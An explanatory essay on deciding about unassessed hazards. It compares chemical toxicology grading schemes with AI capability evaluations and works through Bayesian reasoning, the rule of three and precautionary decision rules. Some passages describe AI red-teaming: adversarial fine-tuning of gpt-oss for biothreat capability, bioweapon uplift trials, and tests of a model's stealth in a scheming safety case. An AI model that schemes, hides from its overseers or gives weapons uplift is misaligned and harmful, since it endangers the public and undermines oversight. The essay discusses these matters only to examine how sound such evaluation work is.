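# Deciding about hazards that have never been assessed: chemical regulation and AI

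## Not tested, tested and found safe, and tested without an answer

Regulators, companies and courts often have to decide about a possible danger before anyone has tested for it. Toxicologists and lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades with industrial chemicals, and people who write rules for artificial intelligence now face it too. An *unassessed hazard* is a possible source of harm that nobody has adequately tested or studied. How to treat one depends on what, if anything, the lack of evidence implies, and on who has to gather the missing evidence.

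Neither diethylamine nor 4-methylcyclohexanemethanol (MCHM) has any record of causing cancer, but that is meaningful evidence of safety only for diethylamine. The US government's National Toxicology Program had rats and mice breathe diethylamine, an industrial chemical, for two years and found no increase in tumours. The study is listed among the long-term cancer reports on the program's *Toxicology/Carcinogenicity* page. MCHM is an oil that coal companies use to clean coal. In January 2014, about 10,000 gallons of a mixture containing mostly MCHM leaked into the Elk River in West Virginia, upstream of a plant that supplied water to some 300,000 people. The program then studied MCHM in rats, mice, fish, worms, bacteria and cells, but its *West Virginia Chemical Spill* summary lists no two-year cancer study. The closest studies were short tests for DNA damage.

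There is a similar pair among AI models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it a web browser. In tests, the retrained model did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which was itself below the level of biological capability that the company calls High. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, also open-weight, in April 2026. Its model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but contains nothing about biological weapons or any other dangerous ability. DeepSeek may have tested for such abilities without publishing the results. Neither document reports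 a dangerous biological capability, though only the OpenAI paper reports testing for one.

An outside test does not always fill the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4 that same month and put it about eight months behind the leading models. The nine benchmarks covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some of the science questions were about biology, but none of the benchmarks measured how much the model could help someone develop a weapon.

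### What a blank can mean

An empty cell in a table of dangers can mean that nobody has assessed the hazard, as with MCHM and cancer. It can also mean a *negative finding*, where a test for the hazard did not find it, or an *inconclusive result*, where the test was done but its outcome supports neither "hazardous" nor "not hazardous".

The National Toxicology Program has separate grades for these outcomes. It grades each experiment separately (male rats, female rats, male mice, female mice), so one chemical can receive four different grades. "No evidence" is the grade for a negative finding. "Equivocal evidence" means a marginal increase in tumours that the chemical may have caused. The plain-language version from the National Toxicology Program (2026) says the substance "may or may not" be able to cause cancer. An "inadequate study" has flaws so serious that its results can't be interpreted,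 so the hazard remains unassessed even after two years of expensive work.

The program warns that a chemical with negative results may still be a carcinogen, because each experiment covers only a limited set of conditions. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook of the World Health Organization's cancer agency, requires several high-quality studies in humans before the evidence can be said to suggest that an agent does not cause cancer. The studies must agree with each other and cover the full range of exposures people are known to encounter. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the cancers, populations and exposure levels studied, and a very small risk can never be excluded.

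Other labels cover several cases that the program separates. IARC uses "inadequate evidence" in humans when there are no data, when the data are poor, and when good studies conflict. Most agents that fit none of its carcinogen categories go into Group 3, "not classifiable", which IARC says is not a finding of safety. But an agent with thorough negative studies also goes into Group 3. The experts may add a sentence saying that it is well studied, but a reader who sees only the group number will miss it. An earlier version of the scheme had a Group 4 for agents that were probably not carcinogenic, but the 2019 version does not. A chemical that nobody has studied usually isn't put in Group 3, because IARC takes up new agents only where there is some evidence to assess.

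The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies the evidence differently. Its 2005 cancer guidelines, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Dioxin and Related Compounds* (2006), reserve "not likely to be carcinogenic" for chemicals with robust negative evidence, such as well-conducted negative studies in both sexes of two animal species. They use "inadequate information" for chemicals with weaker negative results, conflicting results or no information at all.

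| Scheme | Unassessed | Inconclusive | Negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Toxicology Program, per experiment | No entry, or "inadequate study" | "Equivocal evidence" | "No evidence" |
| EPA guidelines of 2005 | "Inadequate information" | "Inadequate information", or "suggestive evidence" if results lean towards harm | "Not likely" if robust, otherwise "inadequate information" |
| IARC | No entry, or Group 3 | Often Group 3 | Group 3, with an optional sentence |

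Tables about AI have the same problem. The main instrument here is the *capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do a specified thing, such as give expert help towards a biological weapon. Developers usually run these tests themselves and publish some of the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) has a table showing which of seven companies had tested whether a model helps real people plan such a weapon. Anthropic had one trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The entry for the other six companies is "None", which means no trial, but someone skimming the row could easily take it to mean no uplift. By contrast, an entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*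 (2025) records that a developer had tested its model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the model stayed below the company's alert threshold.

Grades can mislead in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral an F for risk assessment. The grade is for a company's work in assessing risk, so a company with harmless models could also get an F if it never tested them.

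Even when a report gives a score, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the capability or that the test was weak. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests and found that all of them gave few examples of the test material and little detail about *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. If that effort was weak, a low score is poor evidence that the model lacks the capability. Developers themselves describe some results as inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons-related misuse, it called this a precautionary decision and pointed to the model's improving test results, but did not claim to have found the dangerous capability.

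Readers benefit when a safety report states which results it leaves out. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model, from its general model GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the model's system card (OpenAI's name for a safety report), omits results outside biology, explaining that in those areas the model is comparable to GPT-5.5 and had the same safety training. Readers can disagree with that reason, but they know that results were left out.

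It is sometimes unclear whether there is a gap in testing. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a forum post, Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained that OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. They later conceded that Pro is probably the same model using more computing for each answer. On that view, the tests of Thinking already cover Pro. They held to their recommendations anyway, because the model can do more with the extra computing than without it, and because OpenAI had itself tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology. The dispute is over whether a test of the model also counts as a test of the model with extra computing.

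Some hazards go untested because nobody has thought of them. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930 and promoted them, accurately, as neither poisonous nor flammable. Chemists did not connect them with damage to the ozone layer until 1974. People can count the blanks in a table of hazards and work to fill them, but a table from 1930 would have had no column for ozone damage, so nobody would have seen that a test was missing.

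### Hazard and risk

A *hazard* is something that could do harm. *Risk* is how likely and severe that harm is, given how much people are exposed. IARC identifies cancer hazards even where the risk looks low, partly because many populations' exposure is unknown.

MCHM shows how far apart the two can be. Before the spill, no study that followed the standard protocols had examined its effects on pregnancy. The National Toxicology Program published one in 2020, in which pregnant rats received up to 400 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. At that dose, 15.8% of the fetuses had malformations of the ribs, breastbone or spine, against 1.0% in the untreated group, and the program concluded that there was "clear evidence" of harm to development. So the hazard exists, at least in rats. But a pregnant woman drinking water at the limit federal health agencies set after the spill, 1 part per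 million, would take in an estimated 0.04 milligrams per kilogram a day. The highest dose that had no effect on the rat fetuses was 200 milligrams per kilogram a day, 5,000 times as much.

Data on exposure can be missing too. Two days after the spill, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Failed TSCA collides with the real world in West Virginia chemical spill* (2014) pointed out that the public could not learn how much MCHM American industry made and used, because the sole US manufacturer, Eastman Chemical, had declared the figure confidential.

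With AI, the hazard is a model's ability to help with a biological attack, and the risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has, and what help an attacker could get elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers assessed the risk of releasing gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026). They found that it might add marginally to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models, and so judged that the net new harm from releasing it would be limited. The distinction between hazard and risk is useful in practice when a hazard is unassessed, because limiting exposure lowers the risk whatever the missing test would have found.

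### Defaults and burdens

A chemical is always either on sale or not, so somebody's choice is in force even when nobody is making a new one. People in West Virginia needed to know whether they could drink the water years before the rat studies would be done. The federal agencies set their limit of 1 part per million using the little data they had. Another evaluation of the same data used different adjustment factors and arrived at 0.12 parts per million.

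Delays this long are common. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Research Council reported that many of the EPA's risk assessments were taking 10 to 20 years. Meanwhile, state and federal agencies kept making decisions, and nobody knew whether those decisions protected health. The EPA had been working on its assessment of trichloroethylene, the most common organic contaminant in groundwater, since the 1980s. The council advised assessors to estimate the probability of harm under "take no action" as they would for any other option.

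A *default* is the assumption or action that applies until specific evidence displaces it. Some defaults are scientific assumptions. EPA (2005) uses the term "default options" for the approaches it can apply when information about an agent's health effects is unavailable, limited or poor. Others directly determine what people may do. An *evidentiary default* allows a product until there is evidence that it is harmful, and a *precautionary default* restricts it until there is evidence that it is safe enough.

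The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), passed in 1976, is the main US law on industrial chemicals. For most of its history, it generally let companies sell a chemical unless the EPA had grounds to restrict it. The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, instead requires companies to register most chemicals they make or import in quantity, with safety data, before selling them. The EU's slogan for this is "no data, no market".

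Evidentiary and precautionary defaults lead to much the same outcome when there is good evidence of harm or safety. When a hazard hasn't been assessed or the results are inconclusive, an evidentiary default leaves the product on the market, while a precautionary default keeps it off. Neither gives much protection against a hazard nobody has listed, because a law can require only the tests that someone thought to write into it.

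Lawyers divide the duty to prove something into two burdens, and a dispute over a rental deposit shows both. A landlord keeps a departing tenant's deposit because, he says, she stained the carpet, and she sues. Suppose the law, as it commonly does, treats the money as hers by default unless he shows damage. The landlord then has the *burden of production*, the duty to supply evidence on the question, such as a photograph or a cleaner's bill. If he supplies none, he loses, even if the tenant says nothing. Now suppose he brings photographs, but she answers that the stain was there when she moved in, and neither of them took a picture that day. The judge cannot tell who is right. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses when the evidence leaves the question open. Here the landlord has that burden too, so he loses.

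A law can also split the burdens by making a chemical company pay for the tests while requiring the regulator to prove harm from the results. The company would then have to get the hazard assessed, but an inconclusive result would leave the chemical on sale. To keep the chemical off the market in that case too, the law must also place the burden of persuasion on the company.

Some proposals for AI would place the burden of both missing and inconclusive test results on the developer by requiring a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators in nuclear power and other high-hazard industries already write them. A developer with no test results would have little evidence to include, and a developer with inconclusive results would still have to explain why the system is safe enough.

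## What can be inferred when no test has been done

Default rules and burdens of proof determine how a product is treated while evidence is missing, which is a separate question from how likely it is to be harmful. A lack of reported harm lowers the probability of a hazard only to the extent that a real hazard would probably have been reported.

Suppose 200 of 2,000 new products, or 10%, are hazardous. That 10% is the *prior probability*, the probability that a product is hazardous before anyone has evidence about that particular product. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of hazardous products and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If somebody tests all 2,000, the test misses 40 of the hazardous products and correctly clears 1,710 of the 1,800 safe ones. So 40 of the 1,750 products with a negative result, or about 2.3%, are hazardous. If nobody runs the test, the probability for each product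 stays at 10%.

Often a buyer doesn't know whether anyone has run the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody tested a given product and published the result, and that the buyer would have heard about a bad result but could easily have missed a clean one. Of the 200 hazardous products, 60 were tested and 48 got a bad report. Of the 1,800 safe ones, 540 were tested and 27 got a bad report by mistake. That leaves 1,925 products with no bad report, of which 152, or about 7.9%, are hazardous. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the probability that a product is hazardous only slightly, from 10% to 7.9%, because nobody published a result for 1,400 of those 1,925 products.

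The general formula is Bayes' rule:

probability of hazard given silence = (prior × chance of silence if hazardous) ÷ (prior × chance of silence if hazardous + (1 − prior) × chance of silence if safe)

How much an absence of evidence of harm should change the prior depends on the ratio between the chance of that absence if the hazard is real and the chance of it if the hazard isn't. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the prior stays the same.

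| What the buyer knows | Chance of this if hazardous | Chance of this if safe | Probability of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test flagged the product | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Nobody ran the test | Same | Same | 10% |
| No bad report, with a 30% chance that somebody tested and published | 76% | 98.5% | 7.9% |
| The test was negative | 20% | 95% | 2.3% |

The 7.9% figure depends on which results testers publish and which the buyer would notice. If the buyer would have noticed clean results too, finding no results means that nobody published any. That is 70% likely whether the product is hazardous or safe, so the probability of hazard returns to 10%. If testers publish clean results and withhold bad ones, the buyer would find nothing for 94% of hazardous products and 71.5% of safe ones, so the probability of hazard rises to 12.7%.

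### Zero failures in n trials

Some hazards are failures that happen in a fraction of uses, such as an allergic reaction to a drug. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%, because a product that fails in 1% of uses would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. With no trials, every failure rate fits the data equally well, so there is no upper limit.

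Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their keyhole operations. They said it applied to series of more than 30 patients. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) made the same point by saying that if n patients have had no reactions, three reactions in the next n are quite possible.

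A low limit on the failure rate can still allow a lot of harm, since a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this problem for AI models, which developers test on many orders of magnitude fewer queries than the public will send. The paper proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test, and then extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small set to the riskiest in a much larger one. The forecasts can be sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

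The rule of three requires independent trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines what happens when tests of AI models aren't independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. With groups of ten similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1.9 prompts carry about as much information as one independent prompt. On that approximation, which Kaur calls a heuristic, 300 clean trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. In the extreme case, a skilled attacker who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly argues that the tests of a model's stealth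 were less independent than their number suggested.

The trials must also resemble real use. Unrepresentative trials may remove the limit, whereas correlated trials only loosen it. A product that fails only in conditions the test leaves out can pass every trial and still fail in nearly every real use. A drug trial that follows 300 patients for a week puts no limit on cancers that take twenty years to appear. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attackers' prompts.

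Even when both conditions hold, a cautious person should not always use the limit, because overestimating a test's error rate can mean underestimating the danger it detects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and treating that upper limit as the actual rate gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The paper's best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, raises her chance to 5.3%.

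### Where the prior comes from

The 10% in the worked example is an assumption. For a real untested product, the natural estimate is the rate of hazard among similar tested products.

Winkler and colleagues show how much the starting estimate can matter. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. Winkler and colleagues instead used the old agent's rate as their starting estimate for the new one, with a 95% chance that the true rate was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, that limit fell to 0.11%.

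This answer is reliable only to the extent that the two agents are alike. If the new one harmed 1% of patients, there would still be about a 19% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the trial could easily fail to reveal a bad prior. Using a "noninformative" prior, meant to represent knowing nothing, doesn't avoid the problem. Statisticians have several, and Winkler and colleagues found that they disagree badly when there are no failures to count. After ten trials without a failure, the upper 95% figure ranges from nearly zero to 23.8%, depending on which prior the analyst picks.

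A rate among tested products can also mislead because people rarely choose what to test at random. In the example of 2,000 products, 10% are hazardous overall. If testers focus on suspicious products and test 60% of the hazardous ones and 30% of the safe ones, 18% of the tested products are hazardous, compared with 6% of the untested ones. If testers prefer products that look safe and the two testing percentages swap, about 5% of the tested products are hazardous, compared with 16% of the untested ones. The lack of a test can therefore be evidence about whether a product is hazardous, if one knows why nobody tested it.

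Toxicologists have measured how large this effect can be. Zeiger and Margolin (2000), in *The proportions of mutagens among chemicals in commerce*, wanted to know how many of the roughly 80,000 chemicals then in commerce cause mutations. In a test on *Salmonella* bacteria, 35% of the chemicals tested by the National Toxicology Program were positive, as were 56% of those in an EPA database called Gene-Tox. But people had often added chemicals to such databases because they already suspected them, or because they were studying a particular structure or use. When Zeiger and Margolin ran the same test on 100 chemicals drawn at random from those in commerce, only 22% were positive.

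Claxton, Umbuzeiro and DeMarini (2010), in *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*, called the results the best available estimates for organic chemicals in commercial use. With only 100 chemicals, the 95% range around 22% is roughly 14% to 31%, which still excludes both database figures. If nothing else is known about an untested organic chemical, 22% is a much better prior than 56%.

Screening can instead lower the rate. Claxton and colleagues cite a count of 525 marketed drugs, excluding some classes such as cancer drugs, of which about 7% were mutagenic in bacteria. They think the figure is low because drug companies run the *Salmonella* test early and drop molecules that fail it. For a new molecule that hasn't been screened this way, 7% is probably too low a prior.

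The rate also depends on what counts as a hazard. A mutation in bacteria is a warning sign that a substance may cause cancer in people, but it doesn't establish that it does. Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws*, looked at more than 500 of the National Toxicology Program's animal studies. In 259 of them, at least one group of animals showed some evidence of cancer, but the program later classified only 89 of those substances as known or probable human carcinogens. Manuppello and Willett, who both worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes such studies, interpreted the gap as a sign of false positives. It could also mean that the program had too little other evidence to classify many of the substances.

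### Arguments from ignorance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many European policy-makers defended decisions with arguments like "schools should remain open, because there is no evidence that children can get the virus". Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022) use this as an example of an *argument from ignorance*, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. An argument of this form, such as "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects", can be good if people have looked hard for side effects, although logic textbooks have long listed the form as a fallacy.

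In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1995) held that it is often reasonable to draw a conclusion from a lack of evidence. In one of his examples, a passenger can conclude that a train doesn't stop at Hatfield because the timetable doesn't list it and is supposed to list every stop. Walton called this completeness epistemic closure. Many chemicals are missing from lists of known carcinogens because nobody has studied them, so those lists don't have epistemic closure.

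Walton also connected arguments from ignorance to presumptions and the burden of proof. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even if a guilty person could easily have left no evidence. This failure can be a good reason to treat the defendant as innocent without being much reason to believe that they are. Similarly, a law that lets a company sell an untested chemical may be sensible, but it doesn't change the 10%.

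The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the strength of such arguments depends on the probabilities involved. On their account, the textbook examples are weak rather than invalid. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument because no test would reliably show the absence of ghosts, and because ghosts were unlikely to begin with. Some philosophers instead say the fault is an attempt to shift the burden of proof onto the other side. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, reply that this only labels the argument as weak, without explaining why missing evidence is a good enough reason in other cases but not in this one.

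Hahn and colleagues illustrate degrees of closure with a staff picnic. A colleague named Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has answered the invitation yet, this means little, but if everyone has answered, Smith is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. The 30% in the worked example corresponds to the share of colleagues who have replied.

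The researchers also tested whether people reason this way. They gave 72 students short arguments based on a library catalogue, a newspaper archive, hospital notes and a train timetable, and asked them to rate how convincing each one was from 0 to 10. On every topic, students found arguments from what a source stated more convincing than arguments from its silence, but the size of the difference varied. Even arguments that something must be true because nobody has denied it, the form used for ghosts, averaged 3.4. The researchers stress that this is significantly above zero, but that is weak evidence because the scale has no negative numbers. The variation between topics supports their view better, because a rule against the form of the argument would apply equally to every topic. The results show that the students' intuitions roughly follow the factors in Bayes' rule, but not that the students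 were right.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, questioned the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in a 2009 paper. His main example was fossils. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then looking and failing to find one must be at least slight evidence that they don't. But the failure can be much weaker evidence than the find would be, because fossils are rare even when the ancestor existed. Similarly, for the buyer who has heard nothing, a bad report would multiply the odds of hazard by 16, while the lack of one cuts them by only about 23%. Sober also discussed a fishing net whose holes are too big to hold small fish, so that a catch without small fish is no evidence about whether the lake has any.

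In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer observes that geologists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it prompts them to investigate related hypotheses. The example counts against the view that missing evidence matters only when finding it was highly likely, but not against Bayes' rule, which has no such requirement. In the worked example, a hazardous product had only a 24% chance of getting a bad report, and the lack of one was still weak evidence that the product was not hazardous. Brewer's point about investigation also applies well to untested products, where a good response to having no reports is to find out whether anyone looked.

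The slogan is true of the product that nobody tested, because its probability of hazard stays at 10%. It is false of the product that tested negative, whose probability falls to 2.3%, unless "evidence" means proof, which would require 0%. It is nearly true for the buyer who has heard nothing and doesn't know whether anyone tested the product, because the probability falls only to 7.9%. People usually quote the slogan against those who assume an untested product is safe, as regulators do when they leave untested chemicals out of their risk estimates. But a missing test is not evidence of harm either, so someone who puts the untested product at 50% because "we just don't know" makes the opposite error.

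## Choosing what to do before the evidence exists

A 10% chance of hazard is a good reason to keep some products off the market and a poor reason to keep others off, depending on what each kind of mistake would cost. Withholding a safe product loses its benefit, B. Releasing a hazardous one causes a loss, L. If the probability of hazard is p, releasing the product brings an expected gain of (1 − p) × B and an expected loss of p × L, while withholding it brings neither. So withholding is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

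p > B ÷ (B + L)

Suppose B is 1 unit for one of the 2,000 products in the worked example. If L is 19, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. An untested product has a 10% probability of being hazardous, so the regulator should withhold it. A negative test lowers that probability to 2.3%, so the regulator should then release it. If L is only 4, the threshold is 20%, and the regulator should release the product even without a test. A precautionary default therefore suits the first case and an evidentiary default suits the second, although the probability of hazard is the same in both.

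The formula needs B and L in the same unit, which is hard when one is money and the other is lives. It also compares only averages, and people often care about more than averages. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80. A regulator who shares that attitude can allow for it by setting L higher. Allowing for who gains and who loses is harder. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* covers, objects to adding up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them. The formula gives the same result whether the people at risk are customers who chose the product or neighbours of the factory who didn't.

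### What a test is worth

The regulator can also test first. Suppose L is 19. Withholding all 2,000 untested products produces no gain or loss. If the regulator tests them all and releases those with a negative finding, the 1,710 safe ones produce a gain of 1,710 units and the 40 hazardous ones that the test missed produce a loss of 760. The net gain is 950 units, or 0.475 per product tested.

If L is 4, the regulator would release all 2,000 products without a test, gaining 1,800 units and losing 800. Testing first would gain 1,710 units and lose 160, a net improvement of 550 units, or 0.275 per product.

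| Per product, with B = 1 | L = 19 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 20% |
| Best choice without a test | Withhold | Release |
| Value of that choice | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of testing first | 0.475 | 0.775 |
| What the test adds | 0.475 | 0.275 |

These figures exclude the price of the test and the losses from delay. If the two together are less than about a quarter of a safe product's benefit, testing first is the best choice in both cases. Testing can therefore be justified under a precautionary default, because it lets safe products onto the market, and under an evidentiary default, because it stops hazardous products that would otherwise be sold.

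A test is useless if no result would change the decision. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of a patient who has a 98% probability of disease after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat anyone above 50% would treat this patient either way. The same thing happens in the worked example if L is 50. The threshold is then just under 2%, so the regulator should withhold even a product that tested negative, and only a more sensitive test would help.

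When testing has a cost, two probability thresholds separate acting without a test, testing first, and not acting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived them for doctors deciding whether to treat, test or withhold treatment. Suppose the test in the worked example costs 0.1 units. With L at 19, the regulator should release a product without testing if its probability of hazard is below about 1%, test it between 1% and 18%, and withhold it without testing above that. With L at 4, the range for testing is about 5% to 49%. The untested product has a 10% probability of hazard, so the regulator should test it in either case.

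### False alarms and missed hazards

The test in the example wrongly flags 90 safe products and misses 40 hazardous ones. A laboratory can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence it requires before flagging a product. Suppose a stricter test, which requires less evidence to flag a product, catches 95% of hazardous products but also flags 20% of safe ones. With L at 19, the stricter test is worth 0.625 units per product instead of 0.475. With L at 4, it is worth 0.70 instead of 0.775, because the extra false alarms lose more value than the extra catches save.

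Scientists usually guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed effects, since a false discovery can mislead later research. Some philosophers think that scientists who advise regulators should consider the consequences of each kind of error when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. MacGillivray rejects this view, known as the argument from inductive risk, in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. He thinks risk assessors should estimate the probabilities as accurately as they can and leave the consequences of error to an explicit decision afterwards. His opponents reply that assessors make dozens of choices on the way to a probability, such as which model to use, and have to settle each one somehow. MacGillivray answers that they can run several models and report how much the results differ.

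The worked example supports MacGillivray on one point. Suppose an assessor raises the estimate for the untested product from 10% to 25% to be safe, then passes it to a regulator whose L is 4. The regulator has already counted the seriousness of the harm in L, which puts the threshold at 20%. Because both have been cautious about the same danger, the estimate exceeds the threshold, and the regulator withholds a product they would have released based on the true estimate.

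The National Academies' *Approaches to Accounting for Uncertainty* describes how several protective assumptions, each reasonable alone, can together lead to precautions that cost far more than they are worth. Risk analysts call this compounding conservatism. It is unclear how often it happens. A 1994 analysis found that the caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less notably in others.

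### Harm that cannot be undone

Whether to sell a product while it is being tested depends on whether the harm would stop when sales did. Suppose the product with L at 4 would sell for ten years, with its benefits spread evenly over that time, and the test takes two years. If harm also builds up evenly and stops when the product leaves the market, the best plan is to sell the product during the test and withdraw it if the result is bad. That plan is worth 0.72 units, compared with 0.62 for keeping the product off the market until the result arrives.

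Now suppose a hazardous product does all its damage as soon as it goes on sale, and the damage is permanent. Selling during the test is then worth 0.46, less than the 0.5 from never testing, because a bad result comes too late to prevent the harm and a false alarm still takes a safe product off the market. Waiting for the result is worth 0.60 and becomes the best plan. A developer deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights faces this second kind of choice, because it can't recall the copies people download.

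In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and its outcome is uncertain, a decision-maker who can expect to learn more has a reason to wait. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, waiting two years and then releasing the product without having learned anything would be worth 0.32. Learning the test result raises that to 0.60, so the quasi-option value is 0.28. This exceeds the 0.18 lost through delay, so it is worth waiting. The reasoning does not assume that the decision-maker dislikes risk.

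Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not the decision-maker went ahead, a condition that Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. This condition holds for a two-year animal study, but not for a side effect that appears only after many thousands of people have used a product. In that case, regulators may learn more from a small, closely watched release than from waiting. The original result also concerns all-or-nothing choices, and does not always hold when a regulator can decide how much of something to allow.

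Precautions can be irreversible too. Money spent on equipment that serves only one purpose can't be recovered if the danger turns out not to exist. Waiting can also be irreversible. While governments wait for better evidence about climate change, greenhouse gases keep building up, and they stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

### When nobody can defend a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Even without a measured probability, a rough range is often enough to use the threshold formula. With L at 19, someone who can say only that the probability of hazard is between 10% and 40% knows that the product should stay off the market without further evidence. With L at 4, the same range includes values on both sides of the 20% threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision.

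*Maximin* is a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome of withholding a product is 0 and the worst outcome of releasing it is −L, so maximin always withholds, even when the product has tested negative and however large B is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a choice between an option that yields either 7 or 6 and one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the circumstances that yield 7 or 15 are 99% likely.

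The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end unacceptably.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that these conditions make the decision easy. When they hold, many rules that usually conflict with maximin lead to the same choice, so the restricted rule gives little guidance about harder cases.

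*Minimax regret* takes lost benefits into account. The regret from a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best alternative would have, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Releasing a hazardous product brings a regret of L, and withholding a safe one brings a regret of B, so the rule withholds whenever L is greater than B. In this two-way choice, the threshold formula gives the same answer when the probability of hazard is 50%. Someone who adopts the rule to avoid guessing a probability therefore acts as though it were 50%, which is far too high for a product like those in the worked example.

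The two rules can also identify different options as the cautious one. In an example of Hansson's, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, fail to save it, or make no difference because the lake will recover anyway. The lake's death counts as −12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink there as −5. Adding the chemical could result in −17 if the lake dies anyway, while doing nothing can't result in anything worse than −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. But doing nothing could bring a regret of 7, if the chemical would have saved the lake, while adding it could bring a regret of at most 5, so adding it is the minimax regret choice. Hansson thinks the maximin choice is the precautionary one here. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule for precaution because it gives some weight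 to forgone benefits.

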